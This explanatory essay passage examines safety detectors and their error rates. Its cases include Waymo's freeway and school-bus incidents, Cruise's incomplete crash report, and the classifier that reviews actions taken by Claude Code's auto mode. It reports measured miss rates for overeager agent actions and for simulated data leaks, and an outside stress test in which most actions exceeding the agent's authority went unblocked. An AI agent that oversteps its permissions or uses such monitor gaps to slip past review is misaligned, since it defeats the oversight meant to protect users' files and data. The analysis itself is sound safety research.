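Detection failures probably contributed to Waymo cars driving into closed construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) records that in June 2026 Waymo restricted freeway driving and promised software that would detect when a car was in such a zone. But Waymo cars had eight further incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo has taken all 4,488 vehicles in its fleet off freeways until it has a remedy. This restriction works even if the cars can't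 recognise a closed lane, but it also prevents freeway trips that would have been safe.

### A classifier that checks a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people who see many of these requests stop paying attention to them. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* gives deleting many files at once as an example of what the classifier looks for.

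The classifier has two stages. The first is fast and tends to block too much. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action more carefully and can clear it. gu-log (2026) and BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* report Anthropic's results.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
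| Misses among 52 real actions in which the agent was overeager | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 artificial data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 20 but roughly triples the misses. It reviews only actions that the first stage has flagged, so it can correct a false alarm or wrongly clear a hazard, but it can't catch anything the first stage missed. Anthropic evidently accepted more misses so that the agent could work with fewer interruptions.

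The 17% miss rate is also imprecise because it is based on 52 actions, about 9 of which were missed. The true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The leak figure comes from a much larger sample, but the examples were artificial.

An outside test produced far worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios that differed in, among other things, how many objects an action could affect and how sensitive the environment was. The scenarios produced 253 actions, which another Claude model labelled, and people checked the labels. Auto mode failed to block 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones (20%).

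The two sets of figures are compatible because they come from different kinds of action. The outside test was a stress test, so its 81% isn't an estimate for ordinary use. But it shows that the 17% doesn't apply to every task, just as a calibrated threshold is valid only for hazards like those in the calibration data. Misses and false alarms were both much more common in the stress test, so moving the threshold alone wouldn't have restored the original performance.

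Auto mode replaces human review, so human review is a useful comparison. Hyrax reports that Anthropic tested both on 1,053 dangerous commands. Human testers caught 143 (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. By the violation arithmetic for a gated agent, a difference this large in catch rate matters far more than any likely improvement in what happens after a catch.

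People may be more careful with their own files than in a test, but their behaviour in real use isn't encouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* states that users approve 97% of requests. Most of these are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how often users miss a harmful one. According to Hyrax, users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than single commands. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its subscription plans, but Enterprise customers still have to switch it on.

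### Counting the hazards

Anthropic could calculate miss rates because it had collected the hazards beforehand, but incident records from the road rarely allow this. Waymo's 24 violations in Austin would mean that its cars illegally passed 2.4% of stopped school buses if they met 1,000 during that period, or 0.024% if they met 100,000. NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, but the answer isn't public.

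The number of violations is also uncertain. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its school buses, and even there the drivers hadn't reported any of the Waymo incidents. The district found them only when it reviewed its recordings after the Atlanta case, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that there are probably many more cases in places where buses have no cameras. NHTSA knew of one incident when it opened its first investigation, but it considered earlier ones likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

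Austin's cameras also record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers. Comparing that figure with the 24 can't show whether human drivers or self-driving cars are better at stopping, because there are far more human drivers and nobody has published how often either group meets a stopped bus.

A fleet can also have a long safe record and still handle some situations badly. Uber's test fleet had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. Those trips are evidence of how the cars handled pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks only if some of the trips involved such a pedestrian. Rivers notes that Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. This can be true even if the cars handle school buses badly, because passing a bus seldom ends in a crash.

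Cruise's records are closer to a count of hazards. NHTSA analysed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians and found five collisions, three of which caused injuries. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the pedestrian. But Cruise itself had identified the reports, so they might omit pedestrians whom a car never detected and did not hit.

Even when a company reports an incident, its account can omit the detector's mistake. According to Fortune (2024), Cruise initially told some regulators only that its taxi had stopped after hitting the woman, and left out that the taxi had then moved again and dragged her. From that account, the regulators would have concluded that the careful behaviour had worked.
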